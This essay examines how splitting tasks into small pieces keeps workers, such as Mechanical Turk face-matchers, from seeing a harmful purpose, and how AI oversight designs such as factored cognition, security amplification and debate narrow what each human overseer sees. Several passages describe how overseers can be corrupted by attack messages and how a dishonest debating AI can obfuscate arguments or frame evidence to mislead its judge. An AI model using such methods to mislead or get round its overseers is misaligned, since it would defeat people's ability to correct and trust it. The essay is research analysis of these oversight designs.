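# How dividing a task among human workers can hide a harmful purpose from them

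## What does a worker lose when a task is divided into small pieces?

Task decomposition means breaking a task into smaller tasks for different people to do separately. Factories have used it for generations, and online labour markets extended it to mental work. Since the mid-2010s, some AI researchers have proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems on problems too big for any one person to check. Someone who handles one small piece often cannot tell what the whole task is for, and so has no reason to object to it. Some of the AI designs deliberately limit what each person sees, because people who see little are harder to manipulate. The same limit can also keep workers from noticing that the project is harmful.

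In *Work the new digital sweatshops*, a Newsweek op-ed of 8 December 2009, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain imagined a project of this kind in which Iran's leaders identified people who had protested that summer over the June election. They would use Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace, where clients known as requesters paid strangers a few cents at a time for small jobs that computers did badly. Zittrain was already using the example in talks that autumn. In the version described in *Humans Minds For Sale* (2009), a blog post by someone who heard him speak at Santa Clara University on 19 October, workers would earn two cents for judging whether a protester's portrait matched an identity photograph.

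Suppose first that one police clerk does the whole job. The clerk receives a photograph of a demonstration and an order to name the people in it, searches the identity-card records, and sends the names to whoever gave the order. The clerk can tell what the work is for without being told.

*The sinister powers of crowdsourcing* (Campbell, 2009), a New Scientist column on Zittrain's idea, describes how the search for a protester could be divided among many workers. Each worker would see a photograph of the protest, or just a face cut out of it, next to five random photographs from the national ID database, and would be asked whether any of the five is the same person. The worker might be in India or the United States, doing this over a lunch hour. With about 72 million Iranians on file, a full search for one protester takes 14.4 million of these sets, and only one of them contains the protester.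 Almost every worker will look carefully and correctly answer "no match". Those answers rule out other people, and a single "yes" gives the police a name. Nobody has lied or wished the protester any harm, and the search works better the more conscientious the workers are.

Zittrain put the cost of the search at $17,000 per protester, based on Mechanical Turk's rates at the time, but the op-ed doesn't show the calculation, and Campbell's version of the task gives a higher figure. At one cent a set, 14.4 million sets would cost $144,000. A government could lower that by showing more faces at once or by searching only one city or age group, and the argument doesn't depend on the exact sum.

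The loss depends on how the task is divided. Campbell mentions an Iranian website that offered rewards for identifying people in photographs of the same protests. Stanford CDDRL's *Jonathan Zittrain on minds for sale*, a summary of a 2011 talk, describes how the University of Colorado's police offered $50 for the names of students photographed smoking marijuana at a large gathering. Anyone who answered those appeals knew roughly what they were helping with and could refuse. The face-matching worker, however, sees only six faces and a question, which would look the same if the purpose were kind. *Life in a clickshop* (Oppenheimer, 2010) reports that after the Haiti earthquake of January 2010, a group called the Extraordinaries reversed the Iran example by asking volunteers to match news photographs from Haiti against pictures of missing relatives. The harmful face-matching task was hypothetical,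 but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) reports that gig workers later unknowingly helped Moscow's authorities detain activists by training facial recognition tools.

In *Ubiquitous Human Computing*, Zittrain (2008) argued that small, disembodied tasks can take away people's chance to judge the "moral valence" of their work, meaning whether it does good or harm. A person can weigh whether to make a career at a tobacco company. Even a conscript, who has no choice about serving, gets signals about the work's effect on the world, but a worker looking at six faces on a screen gets almost none.

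### Terms for dividing a question

When someone divides a question, the original is the parent question and the pieces are its subquestions. For example, "Who is the woman in this photograph?" is a parent question, and "Is she any of these five people?" is one of its subquestions. A parent question can also be a subquestion of a larger one. Identifying the woman may be part of answering "Who organised the march?", and the intention to arrest somebody may appear only at that level or higher.

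Factored cognition is the proposal that hard thinking in general can be divided into short, self-contained pieces, each solved by someone who has not seen the whole. The research organisation Ought ran a project to find out how far this can go. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the contributors as "individual agents who don't know the big picture", so the narrow view is part of the definition. In Ought's thought experiment, a person has fifteen minutes and can delegate to up to 100 fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and can delegate to 100 more. After three rounds of delegation, there can be a million copies at the lowest level.

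Extending this arrangement without end gives HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised tree of people who each answer a question by putting subquestions to other people in the same position. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it in 2016 as a way to specify precisely what a person's considered judgement would be. Nobody could build such a tree, but designers can try to approximate it.

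Iterated amplification is a way of training an AI that starts with tasks small enough for a person to do. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, uses the example of defending a computer network. A person may be unable to do or judge the whole job, but can split it into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest pieces are tasks such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. People demonstrate these small tasks and the AI learns to imitate them. People then break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the trained AI can handle, and the combined answers become training material for the next round. Christiano and Amodei had tried this only on five toy problems, with an algorithm in place of the human. A person who judges a log line can't tell from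 that task alone whether the answer will help defend the network, because an intruder could use the same answer to check whether their own traces stood out.

The overseer is the person or role whose judgements guide or check the AI system. In HCH and iterated amplification, one role can have a great many occupants, and designs differ in how much each of them may read. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes overseers who may look at anything they have time for from overseers who see only inputs from a small fixed set. This limit is meant to keep out messages that could corrupt them.

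A corrigible person or system honestly helps those in charge, including by helping them notice and correct mistakes. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the term very broadly, for AI systems that keep their users informed, help them find out whether they built the right thing, and leave them in control. A worker who tells the requester that a batch of photographs has the wrong labels is clearly corrigible in this sense. The term also seems to cover a worker who warns that the project has turned into a hunt for dissidents, if the requester hadn't realised. But if the requester knows and wants the hunt, the worker can no longer help those in charge by objecting to its purpose.

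### Ignorance, distance and shared responsibility

It is easy to say that dividing a task "hides" a harm and to mean three different things by it.

The worker may not know the purpose of the task. She sees six faces and has never heard of the protest. Zittrain is describing this ignorance when he says workers lose the chance to judge.

A worker may also know the purpose but have only a small or distant part in it. Suppose she straightens and crops photographs before anyone compares them. She knows the police want to identify the people in them. But other people, some of them on another continent, compare the photographs, make the arrest and carry out whatever follows.

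A worker may also know the purpose, do the matching herself, and share the work with thousands of others, any of whom could have taken her place. When several people contribute to an outcome, each may feel less responsible for it, an effect usually called diffusion of responsibility. Sharing responsibility is separate from being distant from the victim. Three officers who drag a protester into a van share responsibility at arm's length from him, while the only technician who can repair the police database shares that job with no one and may never see a prisoner.

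Disclosure alone can cure only ignorance, because only ignorance is a lack of information. If a line at the top of the task states that Iran's police want to identify demonstrators, a worker who reads and understands it is no longer ignorant, but her part is still just as small and just as many people share it. The notice may even be what first makes those two conditions matter to her, since she had no reason to tell herself that her part was trivial while she thought the whole task was harmless.

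If a requester disclosed a task's harmful purpose and everyone carried on working, that would not show that the workers approved, or that secrecy had made no difference to how they felt about the job. Some of them might now know the purpose but feel that the harm wasn't really their doing. Experiments on people who know they are contributing to a harm also can't by themselves show how people behave when they don't know.

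It also helps with an objection that Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara, raised when Zittrain spoke there. According to *Humans Minds For Sale*, Goldman pointed out that paying people to do morally questionable things is nothing new. That is true, and it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks distance or shared blame began with the internet. It is a weaker answer to the concern about ignorance, because the lunch-hour worker has had no chance to choose, unlike people who take money for something they know is questionable.

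### What an effective objection needs

Knowing is only the start. For a worker's objection to protect the protester, evidence of the purpose has to reach the worker, the worker has to recognise the harm in it, the worker has to be willing to refuse, and the refusal has to change the outcome. The links depend on each other in that order, so the chance of an effective objection is a product:

P(effective objection) = P(evidence) × P(recognition) × P(refusal) × P(changed outcome)

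Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If no evidence reaches the workers, the product is zero, however brave or perceptive they are. Full disclosure raises the first probability to one, but the other three still limit the product. As an invented example, if half the informed workers recognise the harm, half of those refuse, and one refusal in ten makes a difference, an informed worker has a 2.5% chance of making a difference by refusing.

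In the photograph example, the requester largely controls the evidence the worker sees. Campbell's description allows for showing workers either the protest scene or only faces cut from it. Cropping removes signs of the protest, such as the crowd, the street and any banners. Zittrain's main remedy addresses this control over evidence. He suggested that those who harvest other people's brainpower should disclose what they are doing, and that the law might require it.

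Workers can fail to recognize a harmful purpose even when they see evidence of it. A worker in another country may see the crowd but not know what the state does to people it identifies. A notice about the task's purpose could also be accurate but too vague to help. "Identity verification for a public agency" would accurately describe the search, but it would also describe a passport renewal.

For a class of Zittrain's, Oppenheimer and others posted paid questions to Mechanical Turk workers and found that a majority, "though not an overwhelming one", liked to know what a project was for. The workers also disliked producing spam. These early results offer a little evidence about willingness, but they don't measure refusal, because people can want to know a job's purpose, dislike it, and take the job anyway. In *Zittrain on the Dark Sides of Crowdsourcing*, Goldman thought Zittrain's strongest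 point was the danger of repressive governments using unwitting workers. He still expected disclosure to be an incomplete fix, because some people need cash so badly that they will take the work whatever it is for. A worker who stops because she judges the purpose to be wrong is making a conscientious refusal, which is different from dropping a task because it is dull or badly paid.

A worker who objects alone also has little power to change the outcome, especially in crowd work. When a worker returned an assignment on Mechanical Turk, it became available to other workers, according to Amazon's *Retrieving HIT status*. Answering falsely on purpose was not much more promising, because Amazon let requesters give the same task to several workers and compare the results. This feature was meant for quality control, but it would also expose a saboteur as an outlier. Most refusals would not have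 affected anything important. Someone who refused 1,000 of the 14.4 million sets would have had a 1 in 14,400 chance of refusing the one that contained the protester.

Even widespread refusal might only delay the search. If nine workers in ten refused and the rest kept to their usual pace, it would take ten times as long but still finish, and the requester could speed it up by raising the pay. A refusal has more effect when the worker has a skill that is hard to replace, or when she tells other people why she stopped. Mechanical Turk's workers had message boards, where one convincing post could have reached far more people than a returned task, but a worker would have needed to know what the faces were for to write it.

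## How do factored cognition and low-bandwidth oversight limit what each person sees, and why?

The face-matching worker sees only six faces because the requester needs nothing more from her, not because anyone wanted to protect her. In research mostly from 2016 to 2019, people designing ways to supervise AI limited what each person sees for other reasons. Ought wanted to know whether many small pieces of human work could together solve problems that require hard thinking, so that a system could get better answers just by using more of them. Christiano wanted to protect the people doing the work from manipulation. These two aims lead to very different limits on how much a person may read.

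### Ten minutes on someone else's problem

Ought hypothesized that factored cognition would work with pieces of about ten minutes each. In late 2018 Ben Goldhaber, who ran experiments for Ought, tried a loose version of this with a web app called Relay. Each programmer worked for ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a public collection of mathematical programming problems, then left code and notes for the next programmer, often a stranger. Ought let them divide the puzzle however they liked, to see what strategies they would invent.

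The 103 programmers who took part began 40 problems and solved four. By December 2018, when 98 people had signed up, Ought had counted 281 attempts at the 40 problems, or about seven turns per problem. The low number of solutions is hard to interpret as evidence against the hypothesis, because some players couldn't have solved these puzzles alone either, and 15 of the problems had received fewer than five turns.

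In one failure, a bug in a single line of code survived a chain of 41 players who worked for ten minutes each, nearly seven hours in total. Nobody hid the line, and players could read the code during their turns. But ten minutes is barely enough to catch up on a long document, and a player who spends the turn rechecking strangers' code adds nothing new. To recognize the bug, a player also had to know what the program was supposed to do, and whoever knew what that line was for had left.

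So losing context can hide a mistake much as it hides a purpose. The piece looks normal, and the problem is how it fits with something the worker can't see. The Relay players were better placed than the face-matching worker because they knew the overall puzzle and wanted to solve it. Even a requester who cares only about correct answers has a reason to show people more.

Ought's main app, Mosaic, enforced a division of the work that Relay did not. A Mosaic user sees one workspace, which contains a question, any subquestions the user has asked, the answers received so far, and space for a reply. Each workspace is one node of a tree, and software decides who works on which node next. A Relay player receives the whole problem and everyone's notes, but loses context because the people who wrote the notes have gone. A Mosaic user receives only the context that the author of the subquestion chose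 to include.

In seven one-hour sessions in late 2018, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations used Mosaic, mostly to answer reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. At first each person had about 90 seconds per workspace. This made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting the amount of text, for example to 400 characters. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes needed at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought's tentative view was that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The sessions are evidence about whether people can complete divided work, but they don't show whether anyone would object to it, because the participants knew why they were there and discussed strategy together in a chat.

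### What judges of single steps overlooked

Ought then switched from dividing the work of answering a question to dividing the work of checking an answer. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The argument passed only if every step passed.

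The main analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges checked two-level arguments step by step, the combined verdict was right for 69% of the claims. But Ought chose the cut-off points after seeing the data, and other reasonable settings gave 55% or 59%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

The false claims that got through are more useful here than the averages. Under one plausible setting there were nine, and in eight of them judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. In one case the claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists", and a supporting quotation called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents". On the quotation alone, the claim looks fairly likely. But other remarks in the review, including that one of the group is a college graduate, make it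 clear that the reviewer means immature adults. Ought described the general pattern with two probabilities, where S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A short rebuttal often couldn't fix this, because the context that countered the quotation was spread through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Anyone trying to infer a task's purpose from one piece of it would face a similar difficulty. The face-matching worker would have to notice that nobody has mentioned a court order or a family looking for a relative, which is hard without knowing what information to expect.

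Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of ways to combine short contributions, warned that each person may act sensibly on what they see while a failure goes unnoticed because nobody sees the big picture. To address this, Ought suggested a "reflect" command that would turn the entire tree of questions into data people could inspect. But the inspectors would also work in small pieces, and Ought acknowledged that if people could reliably check a huge tree that way, they might already have the ability they were trying to build.

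### Christiano's argument for showing people less

Christiano's work on security gives a reason to want the narrow view, which so far has looked like a drawback that people accept in order to divide the work.

He imagined many copies of himself working together, each honestly trying to help the group. A copy might still go wrong by chance, for example by feeling an urge to cause mass destruction one day in a million. The group can handle rare, independent failures by checking copies against each other. If three copies vote and each independently goes wrong one time in a million, the majority goes wrong about three times in a trillion.

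Some situations, however, would make the person go wrong every time. Christiano calls such a situation an attack, meaning a sequence of messages that makes someone stop behaving cooperatively, such as a threat, a trick, or a clever argument for sabotaging the project. If ten copies of the person read the same corrupting argument, all ten become saboteurs, so a vote among them is useless. A corrupted copy can also pass the argument on to the others.

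The message needn't come from an enemy. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that in a very large tree, somebody low down will sometimes ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. People pass on the messages they find most compelling, so a message can reach the top whether or not it is true. A worker's accurate warning that the project was hunting dissidents would have to reach the top in the same way.

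Security amplification means combining people or systems into a group that is harder to attack than any one member. Christiano's plan for achieving it starts by supposing that every question has some measurable complexity. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and k_0 the complexity of the simplest pieces, which people can't usefully divide any further. The plan needs k_0 to be lower than k_A. It then runs as follows:

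1. A question arrives with complexity k_A or higher, so it might contain an attack.
2. The group divides it, and keeps dividing, until every piece has a complexity below k_A.
3. No piece that simple can corrupt its reader, because k_A is by definition the complexity of the simplest attack.
4. An attack that would have worked on one person therefore fails against the group. Anything that does work on the group must be more complex than k_A.
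5. The designers build a new group whose members are themselves groups, and repeat the process until a working attack is too complex for anyone to find.

Christiano defined a question's complexity by imagining a person who chooses questions at random, using a mixture of methods. If µ(Q) is the probability of choosing question Q, its complexity is k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so bizarre questions are more complex than ordinary ones. One of the methods is to choose a random question and then take one of its subquestions, so a subquestion shared by many different questions comes up often and has low complexity. For example, "When did this happen?" could help settle both whether an event caused the Great Depression and whether it resulted from the Spanish flu.

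So a piece counts as simpler than its parent question only if nobody can reliably guess the parent from the piece. The argument therefore depends partly on the worker not knowing the parent question, and it is hard to see how a designer could let the worker know it and keep this particular protection.

Christiano acknowledged that his definition of complexity couldn't be the right one, and that the plan also needed a reason to believe that a group of corrigible people would itself be corrigible. He gave an example of how the group could fail to be corrigible without any attack. Suppose one person asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. Someone else then asks which behaviour would be best according to those values. Both questions are innocent, but together they produce a system that pursues its own estimate of what the user wants, which could be wrong,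 instead of staying open to correction. Christiano thought that sensible people could avoid this only if they also understood which kinds of optimisation cause the problem. Presumably they would also need to see enough of the plan to recognise one.

### Meta-execution

In 2016, Christiano proposed meta-execution, a method in which no individual needs to read the whole question. Ordinary delegation doesn't give the protection he wanted, because the person at the top still reads all of it.

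Ought uses the multiplication 351 × 5019 as an example. With ordinary delegation, the person at the top reads both numbers, asks others for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and adds the answers to get 1,761,669. Pointers, labels that stand for information the reader hasn't opened, can replace the numbers. A worker then sees "What is [A] times [B]?" and replies, "Split [A] into hundreds, tens and units, multiply each by [B], and add the results." She has done useful work without learning either number. Someone else may open a pointer and find the digit 3.

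Meta-execution also puts the question behind pointers. A worker might see only that the question "starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Word #2 starts with letter #4, and whoever opens #4 sees an "R". The full request might begin "Read this book", but no one has read even those three words. The group works out, through many such small steps, what a person who had read the question should do next, instead of asking one person to read it and decide.

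Christiano illustrated the security benefit by imagining a worker who goes badly wrong on reading the words "not playing solitaire". The group could represent a sentence containing those words as a claim that somebody, [x], lacks a property, [z]. A different worker would handle [z], the property of currently performing an action, [w]. The group might then use the sentence correctly without any member reading the dangerous phrase. An attacker would have to get the workers to write the phrase themselves, and the workers could make this harder by choosing their wording partly at random. Christiano offered this as a reason for hope but said that he couldn't yet make a convincing case.

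### How little is little enough?

In 2018 Christiano estimated how thoroughly a team could search for questions that work as attacks on an overseer, and he presented his numbers as intuitions. A person who makes up one question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 in a year, so ten people would produce about two million. He suspected that people deliberately looking for weak spots would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random questions would. The team could therefore do the equivalent of testing 100 million (10⁸) random questions, and he would be surprised if it found an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and didn't know where between them attacks would start to appear.

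William Saunders, who later joined Ought, realised that same year that he and others had mistakenly been picturing what he called a high-bandwidth overseer, who has between fifteen minutes and a day to read freely. The security argument depended instead on a low-bandwidth overseer, who can see only a small, fixed set of inputs. This restriction covers the answers that come back from other people as well as the original question. Anything longer has to stay behind a pointer, which the overseer can pass along without opening.

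Saunders treated Christiano's two numbers as sizes for the set of possible inputs, and converted them into things a person might read:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

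Two arbitrary words reach the lower limit because 10,000 choices for each word give 10⁸ possible pairs. More words of typical English fit within the limit because each word is partly predictable from the ones before it.

By this measure, Mosaic was far from low-bandwidth. Four hundred characters is about 70 English words, which on Saunders's conversion allows more than 10⁵⁰ possible inputs. The face-matching task is also well over the limit, since nobody can recognise six people from 24 pixels. A worker can therefore see far too much to be protected from manipulation, yet too little to tell what she is working on. Telling her the purpose would also use up much of a safe allowance of about ten words. "Iran's police want to identify these protesters" takes seven, leaving about three for the task itself.

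Saunders also reasoned that if the set of possible inputs is finite, a lookup table of the overseer's responses could replace the overseer. For 10⁸ inputs at 30 seconds each, filling in the table would take one person about 400 years of full-time work, so a few hundred people could do it in a year or two. Saunders used this to test whether low-bandwidth overseers could do a given task. Anyone who doubts that a large arrangement of lookup tables could do it should also doubt that the overseers could.

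The same test applies to objections. The table always gives the same response to the same input, so it can't match faces for a family but refuse to match them for the police unless the input includes who is asking. A person in this role, such as one of the Mechanical Turk workers Saunders imagined, has the same limit if she follows the rules. She could object to a kind of question whenever it came up, but not to how someone was using it on a particular occasion.

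### Translation, and other abilities that need the whole

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that dividing work into small pieces would leave much of what people know unused. An overseer who is an expert translator, for example, relies on a feel for both languages that she may not be able to explain. People who each see only a fragment of a sentence can't use that skill. The only way Dai could think of for such a group to translate was to imitate a machine translator at a very low level, with each person acting as a "human transistor" and ignoring what the words meant.

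Christiano had already accepted part of this. He proposed to keep dividing tasks anyway and give up some abilities. Nobody would look at the entire sentence, and the translation would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might not know French and could only recommend a dictionary. He hoped that such an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion or so most common questions, would still be universal. By this he meant that enough copies could work out almost anything by reasoning, including how to use outside experts safely.

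He also thought Dai was too pessimistic about translation. People could list the possible meanings of short phrases, combine them, and ask which combination was most plausible. Dai tested this with a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined pupils who could stay in their seats only for moments. The reply was a procedure that splits the sentence at every possible point, interprets both halves, and compares the results. It found one reading quickly, but finding the other would have taken a much deeper tree and perhaps a search through a large database of similar sentences.

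Dai also asked how such a group would learn from its mistakes. If a customer sends back a bad translation, the group has to find which of thousands of small judgments was at fault. Saunders suggested starting from the corrected answer and working backwards, asking at each node which of the answers it received should have been different. Dai doubted that this would work for a judgment about which meaning was more likely, because such a judgment rests on a whole subtree of evidence. The Relay bug was an easier case because it was a single wrong line in a program that Relay's players could read.

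Recognising what a project is for seems more like translating a sentence than multiplying numbers. People usually do it by combining many small signs, such as who is asking, what came before, and what is oddly absent. This makes Christiano's answer about giving up abilities less reassuring here. A group that can no longer translate French can still discover that it needs a translator, but nobody will think to ask an outsider about a harmful purpose that no one in the group suspects.

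### What became of the designs

The low-bandwidth design didn't become standard practice. When the essay on security amplification was reposted on the Alignment Forum in February 2019, Christiano wrote in an accompanying note that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that "meta-execution on its own can't work". Later that year Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, told Dai that an AI trained with a low-bandwidth overseer would probably be less capable than its rivals. He also expected the human to be no longer needed fairly early, once the AI had learned to divide questions by itself. As far as Dai knew, Christiano was still evenly split between the high- and low-bandwidth versions. Interest then faded, and a forum reader who later searched for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" found one passing reference from the previous three years.

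Ought later moved to language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model does the subtasks and one human developer supervises. The developer divides a task such as "What placebo did this trial use?" into steps, runs them, and checks a record of every step to find where a wrong answer came from. Repeatedly finding and fixing errors this way raised accuracy on questions about placebos from 25% to 65%. Unlike ordinary participants in Mosaic, who did the pieces and never saw the whole, the developer can open any part of the process, knows what the task is for, and has the correct answers to compare against. This does much to solve the problem of the surviving bug, but the method lacks the protection Christiano wanted, because nothing limits what the developer reads.

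Human judges are still given narrow views in another line of work, amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI output they couldn't judge alone. Its best-known method is debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. If the output is a contract of several thousand pages, one system can point to a flaw in a few lines, and the person reads those lines. The view is narrow here to save the judge's time and make a hard question easier.

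How much the judge sees depends on the protocol. In *recursive* debate, the systems keep dividing their disagreement into smaller claims. In a coding example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the human judge has to understand only one narrow claim about one piece of the program. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to its crux, so that the judge can check that point without evaluating the entire output. In the formal protocols that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, an algorithm does most of the checking and a human makes only a few judgments. These people are in much the same position as Ought's judges of single steps.

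A dishonest system can exploit this by dividing an easy question into subclaims that are so hard to check that its opponent can't find the false one, even when the opponent knows it exists. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a remedy in which one system divides the question and the other only assigns probabilities to the subclaims. The remedy addresses a version of the Relay problem, in which nobody can locate a fault in a long chain of plausible steps. In this version, someone may have introduced the fault on purpose.

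Experiments with people usually show them more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgments from people who weren't experts in the topics, which included supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so each participant read the question and up to 600 words of argument. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be wrong.

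The gain from debate is modest. The study deliberately started about half of the judges with a mistaken general belief, and random guessing would have scored 50%. Still, the comparison with the single adviser suggests that hearing from an opponent protects people for reasons unrelated to reading less. Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer would avoid a misleading argument by never reading it whole, while the debate judges read the misleading argument in full, along with a reply to it.

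A small, accurate piece of evidence can also mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that a protocol can lead a person to the right verdict on a claim while the framing of true evidence shapes what they take it to mean. In Christiano's plan, honest colleagues choose what each person sees, but in a debate, systems that are trying to win make that choice. Showing the judge less then gives more influence to whoever decides what to leave out, as when a requester crops a crowd out of a photograph.

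Even judges who read a full debate learn only which answer is better supported. They don't need to know who asked the question or how the answer will be used.

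## How much of the purpose can a worker infer from one piece?

Christiano's security plan requires each piece to be simpler than its parent question, meaning that the piece must have a higher probability µ of being picked at random. This requirement sets an exact limit on how well a worker can guess the parent from a piece.

Suppose someone divides a parent question Q into N subquestions, one of which is Q′. In Christiano's definition, half of the random choices work by picking some question and then picking one of its N subquestions. The chance of reaching Q′ through a particular parent is therefore half the chance of picking that parent, divided by N. If the parents that could have produced Q′ are Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then:

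µ(Q′) > [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N

µ(Q′) is certain to be greater than µ(Q) if Q makes up no more than 1/(2N) of the total in brackets. But Q's share of that total is also the chance that a worker who sees only Q′, and knows how common each parent is, would be right to guess Q. So the condition is that nobody can guess any single parent from the piece with a probability above 1/(2N). If each question has 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32. Dividing the question must then throw away about five bits of information about the parent, because 2⁵ is 32.

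Christiano's example of asking when something happened should meet the condition, because people want dates for many reasons. If the only possible parent questions were his two about the Great Depression and the Spanish flu, and both were equally common, a worker would guess right half the time and the condition would fail. The condition is sufficient for a question to be simple but not necessary, because people might often think of a plain question without starting from any parent, and it would then be simple even if the worker knew where it came from.

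### Certain of the harm, unsure of the question

Suppose the police are looking for 32 protesters, and the parent questions run from "Who is protester 1?" to "Who is protester 32?" The questions are equally common, and each produces the same kind of piece, a blurred face in front of a protest banner to compare with five identity photographs. A worker's best guess about which question she is helping to answer is right one time in 32, so the division has removed five bits of information about the question, and Christiano's condition holds. But if she knows that all 32 questions are meant to identify protesters, she can still be certain that the work is harmful.

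In general, the probability of harm is a sum:

P(harm | piece) = the total of P(parent | piece) over all the harmful parents

The condition limits each term, but the terms can still add up to one.

Computer scientists found the same gap in k-anonymity, a method of protecting privacy that blurs a table of personal records until each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues imagine that Alice wants to know why her neighbour Bob is in hospital. She knows his age, nationality and postcode. Four records in the hospital's blurred table fit him, and all four patients have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his. They roughly estimate that in a table of 60,000 people, with three equally common diagnoses and groups of five, about one group in 81 would share a single diagnosis, which would expose 740 people.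 They propose requiring a variety of diagnoses within each group. Similarly, a requester who wants to hide a harmful purpose needs there to be various harmless projects that could have produced the same piece.

A worker can also know the larger question her piece helps to answer and still miss the harm. She may realise that her answer will help identify the woman in a photograph but not know whether the police or the woman's family asked.

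Christiano's condition therefore leaves workers more room to object than it first seemed to. A designer could tell a worker that her piece belongs to a harmful project and still meet the condition, as long as at least 32 equally common harmful questions could have produced that piece. The worker would still depend on someone to label the piece honestly.

### Why harmless and harmful projects share pieces

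Workers can't tell whether a task is harmful when harmless and harmful questions break down into the same subquestions. Christiano's plan encourages this overlap because it breaks questions into simple pieces, which are the ones many questions share. The overlap is also common in paid data work, where people label, transcribe or rate material for building AI systems. Software that recognises objects needs much the same labels whatever its owner plans to look for.

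*'I hope this isn't for weapons'* (Miceli, 2025) describes Fatma, a Syrian refugee who worked part-time for a data-labelling company in Bulgaria in 2019. She marked out satellite images, separating trees from bushes, and cars from people, roads and buildings. Her manager said the client made automatic piloting systems for air transport. Crowd workers had done nearly the same job for Google's contract with the US military, labelling images so that software could tell buildings, trees and other objects apart (The Intercept, 2019).

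Street-camera tasks overlap in the same way. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) describes a task in which workers watched a video from a Moscow street camera and had to say whether a man "runs", "rides a bike" or performs "another action". A company developing self-driving cars could ask the same question. The Bureau also found that Toloka, the gig-work platform that hosted tasks for two of Moscow's surveillance suppliers, had self-driving car companies, search engines and online shops among its clients.

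Requesters also have ordinary commercial reasons to make each piece uninformative. *Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (2018) recommends protecting intellectual property by splitting large tasks into pieces that each reveal very little about the whole application, and giving the pieces to different workers. Josh Dzieza, a journalist who interviewed people doing this work, told Marketplace that projects have code names such as "Pillbox bratwurst" and that the tasks are often too small to show what they are for.

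Harmless companies also withhold their names and the purpose of their projects, so a worker can learn little from the secrecy. If most harmless requesters disclosed both, a requester who disclosed neither would stand out.

Sometimes the work has no single purpose for the worker to infer. Appen, an Australian company that recruits gig workers around the world, built up a catalogue of speech and text datasets and sold them to software developers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). The website of Fatma's client matched the manager's account but also listed drones, including surveillance drones, among the uses of the client's technology. Christiano's calculation starts from a parent question that already exists, but a labelled image can be put to new uses after the worker has been paid, and nothing in the image could have warned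 her about them.

### How clues add up

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a worker's suspicion. In its simplest form it uses odds:

new odds of harm = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the purpose is harmful than if it is harmless. The numbers in the examples below are invented, and nobody has measured these ratios for real tasks.

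Suppose that 1% of the projects on a platform are harmful, so a worker starts with odds of 1 to 99 that hers is harmful. She then sees something ten times as likely to appear in a harmful project as in a harmless one. The odds rise to 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. If she assumed that every project with such a sign was harmful, she would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

Weaker signs can do more if there are enough of them. Suppose each piece contains a sign that is only 1.5 times likelier in a harmful project, and that the signs are independent. The ratios then multiply:

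| Pieces one worker sees | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 10% |
| 12 | 130 | 57% |

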